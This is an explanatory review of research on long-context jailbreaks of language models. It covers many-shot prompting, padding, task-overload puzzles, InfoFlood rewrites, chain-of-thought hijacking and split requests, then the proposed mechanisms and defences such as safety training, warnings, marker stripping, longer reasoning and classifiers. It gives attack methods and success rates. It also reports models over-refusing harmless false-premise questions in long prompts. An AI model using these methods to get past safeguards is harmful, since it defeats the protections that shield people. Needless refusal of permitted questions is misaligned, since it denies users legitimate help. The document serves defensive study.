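Grok's result is less alarming than it looks because the model's score on harmless tasks had dropped to zero by 200,000 tokens, and its score on harmful tasks also fell steeply. An agent that stops refusing because it can no longer follow its instructions is not much use to an attacker. DeepSeek's result at moderate lengths is arguably more worrying, even though the change was smaller, because its score on harmful tasks rose slightly while it remained competent.

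A rising refusal rate is just as hard to interpret. Hadeliya and colleagues suspected that something other than safety training triggered many of the extra refusals. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gives some support to that suspicion. It covers questions with false premises, which a model should correct. Claude Haiku declined to answer 0% of these questions when the prompt was 2,000 tokens long, but 89.6% at 128,000 tokens. For Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, the share reached 78.8% at 512,000 tokens. The questions were not harmful, so the models seem to have become more reluctant to answer for some reason other than harm. Someone who counted only refusals in a safety test could mistake this reluctance for stronger protection.

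Hadeliya and colleagues also found that some agents began a harmful task and refused only after using a tool. These delayed refusals were a small share of the total, but the share was larger in long prompts, especially for Grok. In a real system, an agent might already have gathered information or sent a message before it stopped. Padding after the task description harmed performance more than padding before it, so putting the task last would probably make an agent more capable as well as harder to jailbreak.

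Padding inserted all at once only roughly imitates a long session, in which the agent's own work supplies the extra text. *CyberDualEval* (2026), which tests how models handle cybersecurity tasks that could be used for attack or defence, includes a more realistic comparison. Each of its 50 tasks moves from analysing a weakness to demonstrating it and then exploiting it. It tested GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, both with an empty context at the start of each phase and with everything from the earlier phases carried over.

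In *CyberDualEval*, carrying the history forward lowered the rate of correct refusals by only 3.9 percentage points and did not change the rate of correct compliance. It did change the balance between the model's own refusals and stops by the provider's filter. The sample is small and covers one model, and the paper calls for more runs, tasks and models. Still, the results give no sign that an ordinary working history causes refusals to collapse.

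The main evidence pointing the other way is a brief report by Shah and colleagues. In their initial experiments, o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the same task was part of a long sequence of agent steps. They give no success rates for this. Unlike padding, a history of steps not only adds length but can also make a harmful task look like the natural continuation of work already under way.

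### Giving the model extra work

*Harnessing Task Overload for Scalable Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* was an early attempt to test whether workload, rather than length, weakens refusals. It gave the model a puzzle that required decoding strings of characters with a lookup table. The main tests covered four models that are now mostly of historical interest: Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B.

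The researchers measured success both by searching each reply for stock refusal phrases and by asking the larger Llama 3 70B whether the reply contained specific harmful content. On Llama 3 8B, the attack reached 77% by the keyword method and 64% by the 70B model's judgement, compared with 6% and 1% when the request appeared alone. The gap between the two methods was much wider for a rival attack on the same model, which scored 43% by keywords and only 6% by the 70B model's judgement.

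The overload attack succeeded against Llama 2 between 0% and 6% of the time. Under attack, Mistral complied with every request in one of the two test sets, but it had already complied with a third to slightly over half of them without any attack.

The study varied the workload in several ways, which helps separate the effect of the work from the effect of prompt length. A larger lookup table lengthened the prompt, but the attack's success rate rose and fell with no steady trend as the table grew. Adding more strings to decode had a clearer effect, and larger Qwen models needed more of them before the attack reached its best success rate. So the number of side tasks seems to have mattered more than the amount of text.

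Llama and Qwen made more decoding mistakes as the side tasks included more strings, but Llama 3 8B continued to answer harmless requests well. This suggests that the attack affected refusals more than other behaviour. It does not prove that safety behaviour ran out of a shared resource, since an unusual prompt could have the same effect for other reasons.

In *InfoFlood*, a separate language model rewrites the request in dense, academic-sounding prose. If the target model still refuses, the system analyzes why and revises the wording. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

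| Target model | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | JailbreakHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 96% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 86% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 96% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86% | 75% | 66% |

The claim of success rates near 100% holds for three of the four models on AdvBench and two on JailbreakBench, another standard set of harmful requests. On JailbreakHub, which draws on questions from public websites, no model reached 80%. A request counted as successful if any of several rewrites worked, and success rose over roughly ten rounds of revision before levelling off, so the rate for a single prompt would be lower.

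*InfoFlood* does not seem to be a volumetric attack, despite its name. Its most successful prompts were about 190 to 270 words long, or roughly 250 to 360 tokens. The longest many-shot prompts in the 2024 experiments were about two hundred times as long. InfoFlood's success also declined when its rewritten requests exceeded about 270 words, whereas an attack that depended on volume should generally work better with more words.

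The attack probably doesn't isolate overload either. The rewriting complicates the language, but it also adds false signs of legitimacy and plays down the harmful purpose, so the success rates measure the combined effect. When the researchers compared prompts by their internal representations in Llama 3.1 8B, the rewritten requests were much closer to harmless requests than to harmful ones. They take this as support for information overload, but disguise would explain it at least as well. A model could mistake a harmful request for harmless academic work without running out of capacity to check it.

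### Separating harmful examples, length and difficulty

Dai and Patel held the total number of examples fixed and showed that harmful examples have their own effect in some models. Shah and colleagues' comparison suggests the same for Gemini 2.0 Flash, on which many-shot prompts succeeded far more often than harmless padding. Harmless padding succeeded more often on the other three models they tested.

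Fu and colleagues provide the best available comparison of length and difficulty because they varied both on the same 100 requests. They split each request into pieces that did not individually state the harmful goal, scattered the pieces through the text, and asked the model to put the information together. The simplest version had two pieces that completed each other, the second had three that the model had to follow in order, and the hardest had four, with a connecting idea that the model had to infer. The table gives the average share of safe outcomes across the 15 models.

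| How the request appears | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in full | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two pieces | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three linked pieces | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four pieces and a missing link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Splitting the request lowered safety by 40 to 48 percentage points with no added text. Adding 64,000 tokens lowered it by 5 points when the request was intact and by 12 to 15 points when it was in pieces. Length therefore did more damage when the harmful purpose was already hard to see, but splitting had the larger effect in every row. Most of the loss from added text had occurred by 16,000 tokens, and quadrupling the text after that made little difference.

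The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In the hardest version, added text lowered safety from 93% to 37% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B but raised it from 29% to 64% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. GPT-5.2 changed much less, falling from 92% to 78%.

In this experiment, "difficulty" mainly means how hard the harm is to notice. The models could reassemble harmless requests that Fu and colleagues had split in the same way, so they were not simply failing to find the pieces. They refused harmful requests more often when they had more room to reason before answering, but still gave some unsafe replies. The decoding puzzles in the task-overload study are unrelated to the harmful request, so they come closer to testing workload alone. That study tested models released in 2023 and 2024, including Llama 2, which resisted the attack almost completely.

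## Why might a large input overwhelm safety behaviour, and why might it not?

A large input might weaken a model's refusals in four ways. It could supply misleading evidence about how the assistant behaves, look unlike the prompts in safety training, draw attention away from the harmful request, or give the model other work to do. Researchers have measured parts of the explanations based on misleading evidence and diverted attention, but the other two are still mostly conjecture. "Overwhelm" may be the wrong word, because only the last of the four explanations involves a capacity that could run out.

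Two results from Kim and colleagues help test these explanations. Dummy Latin text made Llama-3.1-70B far more likely to comply after a role-play instruction, and adding harmful examples to a working jailbreak text made the jailbreak fail on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the results we would expect under each explanation.

| Explanation | Effect of meaningless filler | Effect of more harmful examples |
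|---|---|---|
| Examples act as evidence | None | Success rises, then levels off |
| Long prompts are unfamiliar | A change in either direction | A change in either direction |
| Attention or the refusal signal weakens | Success rises if the filler draws attention | Success rises as the prompt grows |
| Side tasks compete with safety | Little, because filler sets no task | Little, unless the examples are hard to process |

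### Examples as evidence

In the Bayesian account, each example of compliance raises the odds that a compliant assistant, not a refusing one, is speaking.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds that the assistant is compliant start at 1 to 10,000, and that a compliant assistant is three times as likely as a refusing one to produce each example. By Bayes' theorem, each example then multiplies the odds by 3.

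| Examples | Odds (compliant to refusing) | Probability of a compliant assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 81 to 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 6,561 to 10,000 | 40% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 10,000 | 86% |
| 12 | 531,441 to 10,000 | 98% |

Dummy Latin text is about equally likely in a conversation with either assistant, so its factor is about 1 and it barely changes the odds. An example of a refusal would have a factor below 1 and lower the odds.

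Anthropic's researchers cite a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that if a model updates in this way, some sufficiently long prompt can bring out any behaviour the model is capable of. The result depends on that assumption, and the prompt might not fit into a real context window.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the account by trying to change the starting odds from inside the model. For each personality trait, they calculated a steering vector, the average difference between the model's internal activity on two contrasting sets of prompts. According to their theory, adding m times this vector to the model's activity shifts the log odds by a fixed amount, a·m, whatever the prompt contains. The number of examples at which the odds become even is then:

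N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

The other symbols mean the same as in the S-shaped curve. With the earlier invented values (b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5), a push of +2 moves the switch from 36 examples to 16, and a push of −2 moves it to 64. In the experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, the predicted switching points correlated closely with the real ones (r = 0.97).

This is good evidence that examples and the model's starting point add up roughly as the theory requires, at least for yes-or-no questions about personality. The evidence is weaker for detailed harmful instructions, which the experiment did not include. Steering also had no clear effect on some models, such as Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini, and the formula fits average behaviour better than individual answers.

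To study what later training changes, Arora and colleagues trained small models on text from five artificial sources and then fine-tuned them on one source alone. Light fine-tuning greatly lowered the starting odds of the other four but left most of the models' knowledge of them intact, so examples could bring the old behaviour back. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the odds shifted. A different method, which also showed the models outputs to avoid, altered their knowledge more. These toy experiments suggest that light training hides a behaviour without removing it, but they don't show that training can never remove one.

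The Bayesian account explains many-shot jailbreaking well, but it doesn't explain either of the test results. If it were right, dummy text should have had no effect. Kim and colleagues suggest that models may pick up a general habit of responding, whatever the content. This might explain why ordinary questions and answers work as filler, but not why essays do, since essays contain no exchanges to imitate. More examples of compliance also can't reduce compliance if the only choice is between a compliant and a refusing assistant. The formulas that the two groups fitted to real models include only those two options and leave out others, such as the model recognising the conversation as an attack.

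### Prompts unlike those in safety training

If safety training consists mostly of short exchanges, a model may not apply what it learned to a prompt of 100,000 tokens. It is plausible that the training exchanges are mostly short, but this is hard to check because developers often keep their training methods private, even for open-weight models.

Shah and colleagues suggest that because a refusal in safety training usually comes straight after the harmful request, a model might learn to refuse a request it has just read but not one it read 20,000 tokens earlier. This would explain why their attack worked best with the request at the start. Hadeliya and colleagues similarly suspect that training on short sequences makes long agent tasks unfamiliar to models. Both groups offer these as possible explanations, not findings.

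The closest thing to a direct test varied the prompt's format instead of its length. In an experiment on insults, Anthropic's researchers swapped the labels that mark the user and the assistant, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes appeared to make the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had used the standard labels. They shifted the whole power-law curve but barely changed its slope, so the unfamiliar labels seem to have helped the attack from the start, while each further example added about as much as before. As examples accumulated, the model's internal representations of the new labels also came to resemble those of the usual ones, so the labels may have become less unfamiliar within the prompt.

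Unfamiliar length cannot explain the early weak point that Kim and colleagues found. With questions and answers as filler, it typically came at only about 500 to 1,000 tokens, which is hardly long enough to be unfamiliar from safety training. With essays, it came at about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. If length alone determined where safety training stopped working, changing the filler should not have moved the weak point so far.

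The explanation fits both test results only because it does not predict whether an unfamiliar prompt will make a model refuse more or less often. The effect may even reverse as the prompt grows. In the agent tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, GPT-4.1-nano refused more often as random padding grew to 200,000 tokens, then less often at 800,000, while its performance kept getting worse.

Anthropic's researchers trained models to respond safely to prompts with up to ten harmful examples. The attack then needed more examples to succeed, but each additional example remained about as effective. This counts against the idea that the attack works only because safety training lacked long prompts, although ten examples are very few compared with the hundreds in a full attack.

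### Weaker attention and a weaker refusal signal

A model produces each new token using attention, which gives every earlier token a weight. The weights add up to 1, so additional text can reduce a harmful request's share. If every token had the same weight, a request of 20 tokens would receive 20% of the attention in a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.1% in a prompt of 20,000. Real models weight tokens very unequally, so this dilution is possible but not certain.

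Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, measured attention and an internal refusal signal in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. In their attack, the model works through a long, harmless puzzle before it responds to the harmful request. On 100 requests from HarmBench, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 100% on Grok 3 Mini, and 94% on both o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet.

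The team couldn't see these models' internal activity, so it looked for the cause in Qwen3-14B, an open model. It averaged the model's activity over harmful instructions, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other to get a "refusal direction". Removing this direction raised the success rate of harmful requests from 11% to 91%. Adding it to the activity on harmless requests cut compliance from 94% to 1%. The direction therefore helps to cause refusals.

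The strength of the signal is a single number:

R = ⟨h, v⟩

Here h is the list of numbers representing the model's activity at the last input token, and v is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If h were (3, 4) and v were (1, 0), R would be 3. A larger R means a stronger push towards refusal.

Zhao and colleagues put the same puzzle in front of harmless requests, openly harmful requests and disguised harmful ones. They cut the model's puzzle reasoning to six lengths, from 1,000 to 47,000 tokens. R fell as the reasoning grew longer for both kinds of harmful request, especially in the model's later layers (its final stages of processing). R changed little for harmless requests. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar pattern.

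The team also compared attention on the harmful request with attention on the puzzle's text in the prompt, using 1,000 to 4,000 tokens of reasoning. The ratio of the first to the second fell as the reasoning grew. Attention is divided among many components called heads, and the team disabled some of the heads where the ratio fell most clearly. This weakened the refusal signal more than disabling the same number of random heads did.

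So there is direct evidence that a refusal signal can weaken as harmless text accumulates. How far this applies to volumetric attacks is less certain, for several reasons:

- The team lengthened the model's own reasoning, whereas a volumetric attack lengthens the user's prompt.
- A puzzle is demanding as well as long, so the fall in R could come from the work and not the length.
- The attention ratio can fall because the puzzle gains attention, even if the request loses none.
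- Disabling a head shows that refusal depends on it, but not that a longer text weakens refusal by the same route.

A single direction may also capture only part of the refusal mechanism. *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety in different languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. The refusal signal could weaken along one direction and the model could still refuse because of another.

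Shah and colleagues use attention to explain why padding on the same subject as the request worked much better than web-page code. They suggest that related text draws attention away from the request, while unrelated text draws very little. If so, dummy Latin should also have been poor filler, but it was among the best on Llama-3.1-70B. They also give two different explanations for why an early request works best, attributing it in one passage to greater attention to the request and in another to reduced "safety attention". Only measurements of attention in long prompts could decide between these explanations.

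Dilution might explain why success sometimes falls as examples are added. In the prompts used by Kim and colleagues, the jailbreak instruction came first and the harmful request last. Extra examples moved the instruction further from the model's answer but left the request next to it, so they may have diluted the attack itself. If so, very long dummy text should also have diluted the role-play instruction, but it clearly didn't at 128,000 tokens.

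### Competition from demanding tasks

The overload explanation assumes that solving a hard problem and judging whether a request is harmful draw on the same limited resource. The decoding experiments on task overload are consistent with this assumption but did not identify such a resource.

A pilot experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that a competing task may not be necessary to weaken safety behaviour. They gave 100 harmful requests to s1-32B, an open reasoning model. It complied with 27% when they cut its reasoning to a short placeholder, 51% when it reasoned for its natural length, and 80% when the prompt encouraged it to reason for longer. These differences are too large to be chance. The extra reasoning did not come from an unrelated puzzle, so long reasoning itself, or the instruction that produced it, seems to have been enough to raise compliance.

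The team also tried its puzzle attack on GPT-5-mini, with 50 requests at each of three reasoning effort settings. The attack succeeded on 72% of requests at the minimal setting, 76% at low and 68% at high. With so few requests, these differences could easily be chance, so the test provides no evidence that a higher setting protects the model.

Fu and colleagues hid harmful requests in long texts and found that reasoning had the opposite effect, with models refusing more often when they had more room to think. The two findings may be compatible, because thinking could reveal a hidden request's purpose, whereas in the puzzle attack the model spent most of its reasoning on something harmless. No experiment has yet shown that this difference explains the conflicting results.

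Overload is a more plausible explanation for puzzles than for volumetric attacks. It doesn't explain why dummy text works, since dummy text gives the model nothing to solve. It also doesn't explain why success fell when a larger number of harmful examples followed a jailbreak text, since more material should use up at least as much of the supposed resource. Measuring R for hard and easy puzzles of the same length would show whether difficulty weakens the refusal signal separately from length.

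### The case against "overwhelming"

Safety behaviour depends on no known resource that a long prompt could use up. Every token passes through all of the model's layers, so a longer prompt also gets more computation. Capacity may still be limited at each token, because the model's activity there is a fixed-length list of numbers that has to represent everything relevant at that point. But Bigelow and colleagues assume, in line with a common theory, that different concepts occupy nearly separate directions in this list and interfere very little. If that holds for refusal, a model can represent a difficult puzzle and a sign of harm at the same time. The experiment on personality traits supports the theory only indirectly.

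A request can also stay recognisable in a large amount of text. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) describes an experiment on 40 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers copied the model's activity at particular points in each harmful prompt into the matching harmless one and checked whether the model then refused. The effect began at the harmful word, such as "bomb", in the early and middle layers, and was strongest partway through the prompt rather than at the last token.

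In the usual kind of language model, the activity at a token depends only on that token and the text before it, so adding 100,000 tokens of padding after a harmful request does not change the activity at the harmful words. Yet Shah and colleagues had the most success when they put the padding after the request. The padding cannot have prevented the model from detecting the harmful words, so it must have affected how the model used that information when it began to answer.

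The same point makes the fall in R that Zhao and colleagues found harder to interpret, because they measured R at the last input token, and the signal could still be strong earlier in the text. *Minionese* also describes work by a different Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found separate internal directions for harmfulness and refusal. Under some jailbreaks, a model may still represent a request as harmful even though it no longer refuses. If long prompts have this effect, they disrupt refusal without stopping the model from recognising harm.

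A request need not lose attention in proportion to the length of the input. A token's weight grows exponentially with a score that the model calculates for it. For a 20-token request to keep half of one head's attention among 20,000 other tokens, its scores have to be about 6.9 points higher than theirs. Among 200,000 tokens, the gap has to be about 9.2 points, only 2.3 more for ten times as much text. A model could learn to produce such a gap, but the arithmetic is not evidence that any particular model has.

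Sending many harmful examples may even reveal the attack, since few legitimate users have a reason to send hundreds of dialogues about crime. According to Kim and colleagues, Meta reported that it had trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking. That training may explain why adding 16 harmful examples made a working jailbreak text fail on Llama-3.1-8B, but it is only conjecture that the model recognised a familiar kind of attack. Repetition is not a reliable warning sign for every model. Repeating a harmful example weakened attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but repeating an ordinary one strengthened them on Llama-3.1-70B.

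Better long-context skill could help a model notice a harmful request, but it could also help the attacker. In tests by Shah and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B gave fewer harmful answers when the request was in the middle of a long text, probably because it missed the request. A more skilful model would find the request and could then either refuse or comply. Skill at learning from examples may also help the attacker, as it seemed to in the Claude 2.0 family. Most of the newer models that Fu and colleagues tested handled plainly stated requests safely in long texts, but better safety training could also explain that result. Separating the effects of long-context skill and safety training would require comparing models with the same safety training but different long-context skill.

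## What protects a model against high-volume input?

Classifiers that check only the model's reply are probably the best protection against volumetric attacks, because the long prompt never reaches them. Further safety training usually just forces the attacker to use more examples, although in one small experiment it made extra examples almost useless. Short warnings around the prompt worked very well in a single test on an old model. These defences can make a model slower, more likely to refuse harmless requests, or less useful with long documents.

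### More safety training

Anthropic's researchers judged defences by how they changed the power law, C · n^(−α) + K. Raising C, the height of the curve, makes a harmful answer less likely at any given number of shots, but the attacker can compensate by adding shots. Bringing the exponent α close to zero makes extra shots almost useless.

Suppose K is 0 and the attacker wants to bring the negative log-likelihood down to some level L. Solving C · n^(−α) = L for the number of shots gives:

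n = (C / L)^(1/α)

Doubling C therefore multiplies the number of shots by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5. The table starts from the same invented constants, C = 10 and α = 0.5, and assumes 340 tokens per shot, roughly the average in the longest prompts of the 2024 study.

| Constants | Shots for a 29% chance of the harmful answer | Shots for a 54% chance | Tokens for a 54% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
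| C = 10, α = 0.5 | 64 | 256 | 87,000 |
| C = 20, α = 0.5 | 256 | 1,024 | 350,000 |
| C = 10, α = 0.25 | 4,096 | 65,536 | 22 million |

An attack with a 54% chance of success still fits in a million-token context window after C doubles, but halving α instead would make it far too long to fit.

The team measured how ordinary safety training changed the curve, using supervised fine-tuning (where the model learns to copy good replies) and reinforcement learning (where it receives rewards for good replies and penalties for bad ones). Both methods raised the curve's intercept, which corresponds to C, and left its slope largely unchanged. The paper's main text and plotted curves show this rise, although one caption says that training lowered the intercept.

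Training on many-shot attacks, with up to ten harmful examples per prompt, had the same result. In the reinforcement learning version, varying the share of these attacks in the training mix, up to half, made no real difference. The supervised version flattened only the curve for harmless examples. The trained model already gave harmless answers and learned nothing from seeing more of them, but it still learned from harmful ones.

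Raising K, the curve's floor, would also be a lasting defence. In this simple model, a K of 3 would keep the probability of the harmful answer below about 5%, however long the prompt. The team saw no significant change in K either.

The researchers acknowledge that a higher C may still be enough to protect a model with a short context window. But they found that combining many-shot prompts with another jailbreak can lower the curve again. In the invented example, a second jailbreak that halved C would reduce the number of shots the attacker needs from 256 to 64.

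### Warnings around the prompt

The same team tried changing the prompt before passing it to Claude 2.0. One defence put 20 harmful questions, each with a refusal, in front of the attack. Another put a short warning before the attack and a one-sentence reminder after the final question. The warning said that the question might be a trick and that the model was free to refuse, but also that the question might be harmless.

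With 205 shots, the attack succeeded 61% of the time without a defence, 54% with the refusal examples and 2% with the warnings. The warnings also kept success low in shorter attacks. The test used 256 questions, so 2% is about five replies. The judge was wrong about 2% of the time, so some or all of those five could be judging errors.

The paper's test questions are described in the main text as being about deception, but in the appendix as coming from every category of harm. The 61% rate of harmful replies without a defense fits the appendix better, because in the main experiment, at 205 shots, Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies to 73% of deceptive requests but averaged 59% across the four categories.

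The refusal examples may have failed because the attacker's examples outnumbered them ten to one. A provider could add more, but the researchers considered a defence that must grow with the attack impractical. The warnings did not have to grow, and the closing reminder's position right before the model's answer may also have helped. However, the test did not separate the reminder's effect from that of the opening warning.

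The warnings total about 70 words, so they add almost nothing to the cost or delay of a long prompt. Their effect on false refusals is unknown, since the team left that question to later work. It matters a good deal because the provider would have to put the warnings around every prompt, and a model warned about tricks might refuse more harmless questions. The attack was also fixed, and someone who knew about the warnings could try to write a prompt that counteracts them.

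The surest defence against many-shot jailbreaking is a shorter context window. Anthropic acknowledged that this would prevent the attack entirely, but did not want to take long inputs away from users. At 340 tokens per example, a 4,000-token window holds about 12 examples, and attacks with 8 almost never worked on Claude 2.0. However, a window that short also prevents users from submitting a contract or a large piece of software. A limit makes more sense for a single application than for a whole model. For example, a chatbot that answers questions about train times does not need to accept 100,000 tokens.

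### Training that flattened the slope

Meta fine-tuned its Llama 3 models on examples of safe responses to prompts containing unsafe demonstrations. According to its technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), this neutralised even attacks with 256 demonstrations and had little or no effect on false refusals or on most measures of helpfulness.

The evidence is weaker than the claim suggests. The report gives no slope, so it is unclear whether the training flattened the curve or only moved the dangerous part beyond 256 shots. Meta used internal tests that outsiders can't repeat, and it focused on its largest model, with 405 billion parameters. It had no set of harmless many-shot prompts that look suspicious, so it did not measure how often the model wrongly refuses them. Across Meta's long-context tests, Llama was safer than one unnamed competitor but refused more harmless requests.

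In other tests on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, many-shot attacks mostly failed for Kim and colleagues but often succeeded for Chen and colleagues.

In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) also found this model easy to attack, and then trained it further. Panickssery had worked on Anthropic's 2024 study. The training set of about 4,000 examples mixed attacks followed by a proper reply, ordinary conversations, and number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt. The attacks contained up to 49 harmful answers or 65 insults.

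They combined this with a change to the prompt. Chat models use special markers to show which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. A provider can strip these markers from whatever the user submits, so that an invented conversation no longer looks like a real one. The attacker can then only imitate the markers with ordinary text. Half of the attacks in the training data contained such imitations.

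The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, rated the reply inappropriate. Each figure comes from 100 attacks with 48 shots, or 28 in the third set.

| Test set | Original model | Original model, markers stripped | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model, markers stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, set 1 | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful questions, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
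| Harmful questions, set 3 | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

Fine-tuning did change the slope. On three of the four sets, extra shots no longer made the harmful answer more likely, and may have made it slightly less likely. On set 1, the curve still sloped in the attacker's favour, even though the set came from the same source as some of the training data. Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would begin to work on that set at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens.

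An attack of the estimated length would fit easily in Llama-3.1-8B's context window. They give the window as 8,192 tokens and describe that length as four times what the model can accept, but Kim and colleagues ran the model on prompts of about 128,000 tokens. Nobody has shown that the curve stays flat at the estimated length.

Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded where Anthropic had failed because they included imitation markers in the training data. They say that without these markers, the model did not generalise beyond the attacks it had seen. The length of the training attacks could be another reason. Anthropic trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery trained and tested over nearly the same range. Their model may have learned to resist only attacks of the lengths it was trained on.

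Stripping the markers worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on harmful questions, but this may be true only of small models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama-3.1-8B resisted partly because it could not interpret the imitation markers. When Anthropic's researchers changed the labels in an attack on the much larger Claude 2.0, it seemed to become more effective. A provider should therefore not rely on stripping alone.

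The measured drawbacks of the fine-tuning were small. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and learned equally well from harmless examples. It scored 7.73 out of 10 on a standard conversation test, compared with 7.85 for the original, a difference that could be due to chance. In long, harmless conversations, however, both judges preferred the original model's replies. On one set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the original in 53% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model in 22%. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this preference to a change in style and expect more varied training conversations to reduce it.

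Researchers also tried to protect the model by adjusting its internal activity so that it would recognise the examples in the prompt as the user's text, not its own. The adjustments were either too weak to stop the attack or so strong that they also disrupted ordinary learning from examples.

The original model's failures at 48 shots are hard to reconcile with Meta's claim about 256 shots. Model size may be part of the explanation, since Meta reported that its 8-billion-parameter models needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter models to be equally safe. The tests also differed. Meta's test ended with a request unrelated to the examples, which may have weakened the attack, and it may not have included insults.

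### Longer reasoning

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more computing time for reasoning protects two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks.

Most of the many-shot tests used mathematics. The model had to solve a problem and ignore any text inside a marked block. The attacker filled the block with examples whose answers were all wrong in the same way, such as always being 42 or always being seven times the correct number. Longer attacks succeeded more often, but at any given length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

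When the attacker wanted seven times the correct answer, a little more reasoning helped the attack at first, and success fell only with further reasoning. The team attributes this to the model needing some reasoning to work out the attacker's pattern and follow it. So a small increase in reasoning effort could conceivably make a model less safe.

These tests are more like protecting an agent from a malicious web page than refusing a harmful request, because the model had a clear instruction to ignore the block and each problem had one correct answer. Longer reasoning gives a model more opportunity to detect that the examples conflict with its instructions. With a jailbreak, the model often has to interpret its rules first.

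The results for harmful requests were less clear. Many-shot attacks using the ordinary versions of the requests succeeded less than 5% of the time, so there was little success for more reasoning to reduce. When the team rephrased the requests in the past tense, the success rate reached 25%, and more reasoning did not clearly lower it. After reading some of the replies, the team concluded that many of the rephrased requests were ambiguous and that answering them might not break the rules. That is plausible, but it means the experiment provides little evidence on whether reasoning protects against clearly harmful many-shot requests.

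In a separate test, 40 people tried to jailbreak o1-preview by any method. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. At the three levels in between, the average stayed at around 16. This suggests that more reasoning makes the model harder to jailbreak, but unevenly. The test was not specific to long prompts.

More reasoning makes every request slower and more expensive, including harmless ones. An attacker may also try to cut the reasoning short. Zaremba and colleagues tested one such attempt together with 64 examples and found o1-mini much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. They point out that a provider can watch for unusually short reasoning as a warning sign.

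The protection from reasoning also seems to depend on earlier training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computing gave little protection to a model only lightly trained against attacks. Those attacks used altered images, so the result may not apply to long text. Zhao and colleagues found that longer reasoning made the open model s1-32B more likely to comply with harmful requests, which is another reason not to treat reasoning effort as a general safety setting.

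### Input and output classifiers

A classifier can stop a harmful exchange even if the jailbreak has already worked on the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic system with two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the whole prompt. After each token the main model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off if the estimate passes a threshold.

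To train the classifiers, the team wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution. Language models then generated examples of each kind, and the team varied them with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. The training data also included automatically generated long-context attacks.

Sharma and colleagues list many-shot jailbreaking among the attacks that the output classifier counters. This classifier processes only the model's answer, so the examples in the prompt do not directly influence it. An attacker could ask for the answer in a code that the output classifier would not recognise, but the input classifier's training covers such requests.

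Long inputs require more computing from the input classifier than from the output classifier. If a user sends 70,000 tokens and receives a reply of 500, the input classifier has to read 140 times as much text. It may also delay the reply, unless the provider runs it alongside the main model. Sharma and colleagues report that their improved system adds 23.7% to computing, but this is a single figure for the whole system and could be quite different for a very long prompt.

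If the input classifier has a shorter context window than the main model, the provider has to split a long prompt into parts. Each part might look less suspicious than the whole, especially if the attacker has spread the request across the text. A provider could avoid this by giving the classifier an equally long window, but this would cost more.

An input classifier that looks for harmful examples will also miss some volumetric attacks. Kim and colleagues showed that repeating one harmless example many times could weaken refusals in Llama models. A classifier could still find the harmful request, and a simple search for duplicate passages should easily detect the repetition, but that search would miss harmless padding that varies.

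Ordinary many-shot prompts are full of openly harmful text. In *Rapid Response* (2024), they had a success rate of zero against a system with an input classifier, Meta's Llama Guard 2. The researchers then found a way past the classifier, so that result applies only to the plain form of the attack.

### The record of classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Sharma and colleagues tested an early version of the classifiers by inviting 405 people to break it, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give, though some extracted part of the information. This version refused far more requests than the later one, so the result shows what strict classifiers can do when the provider accepts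 many false refusals.

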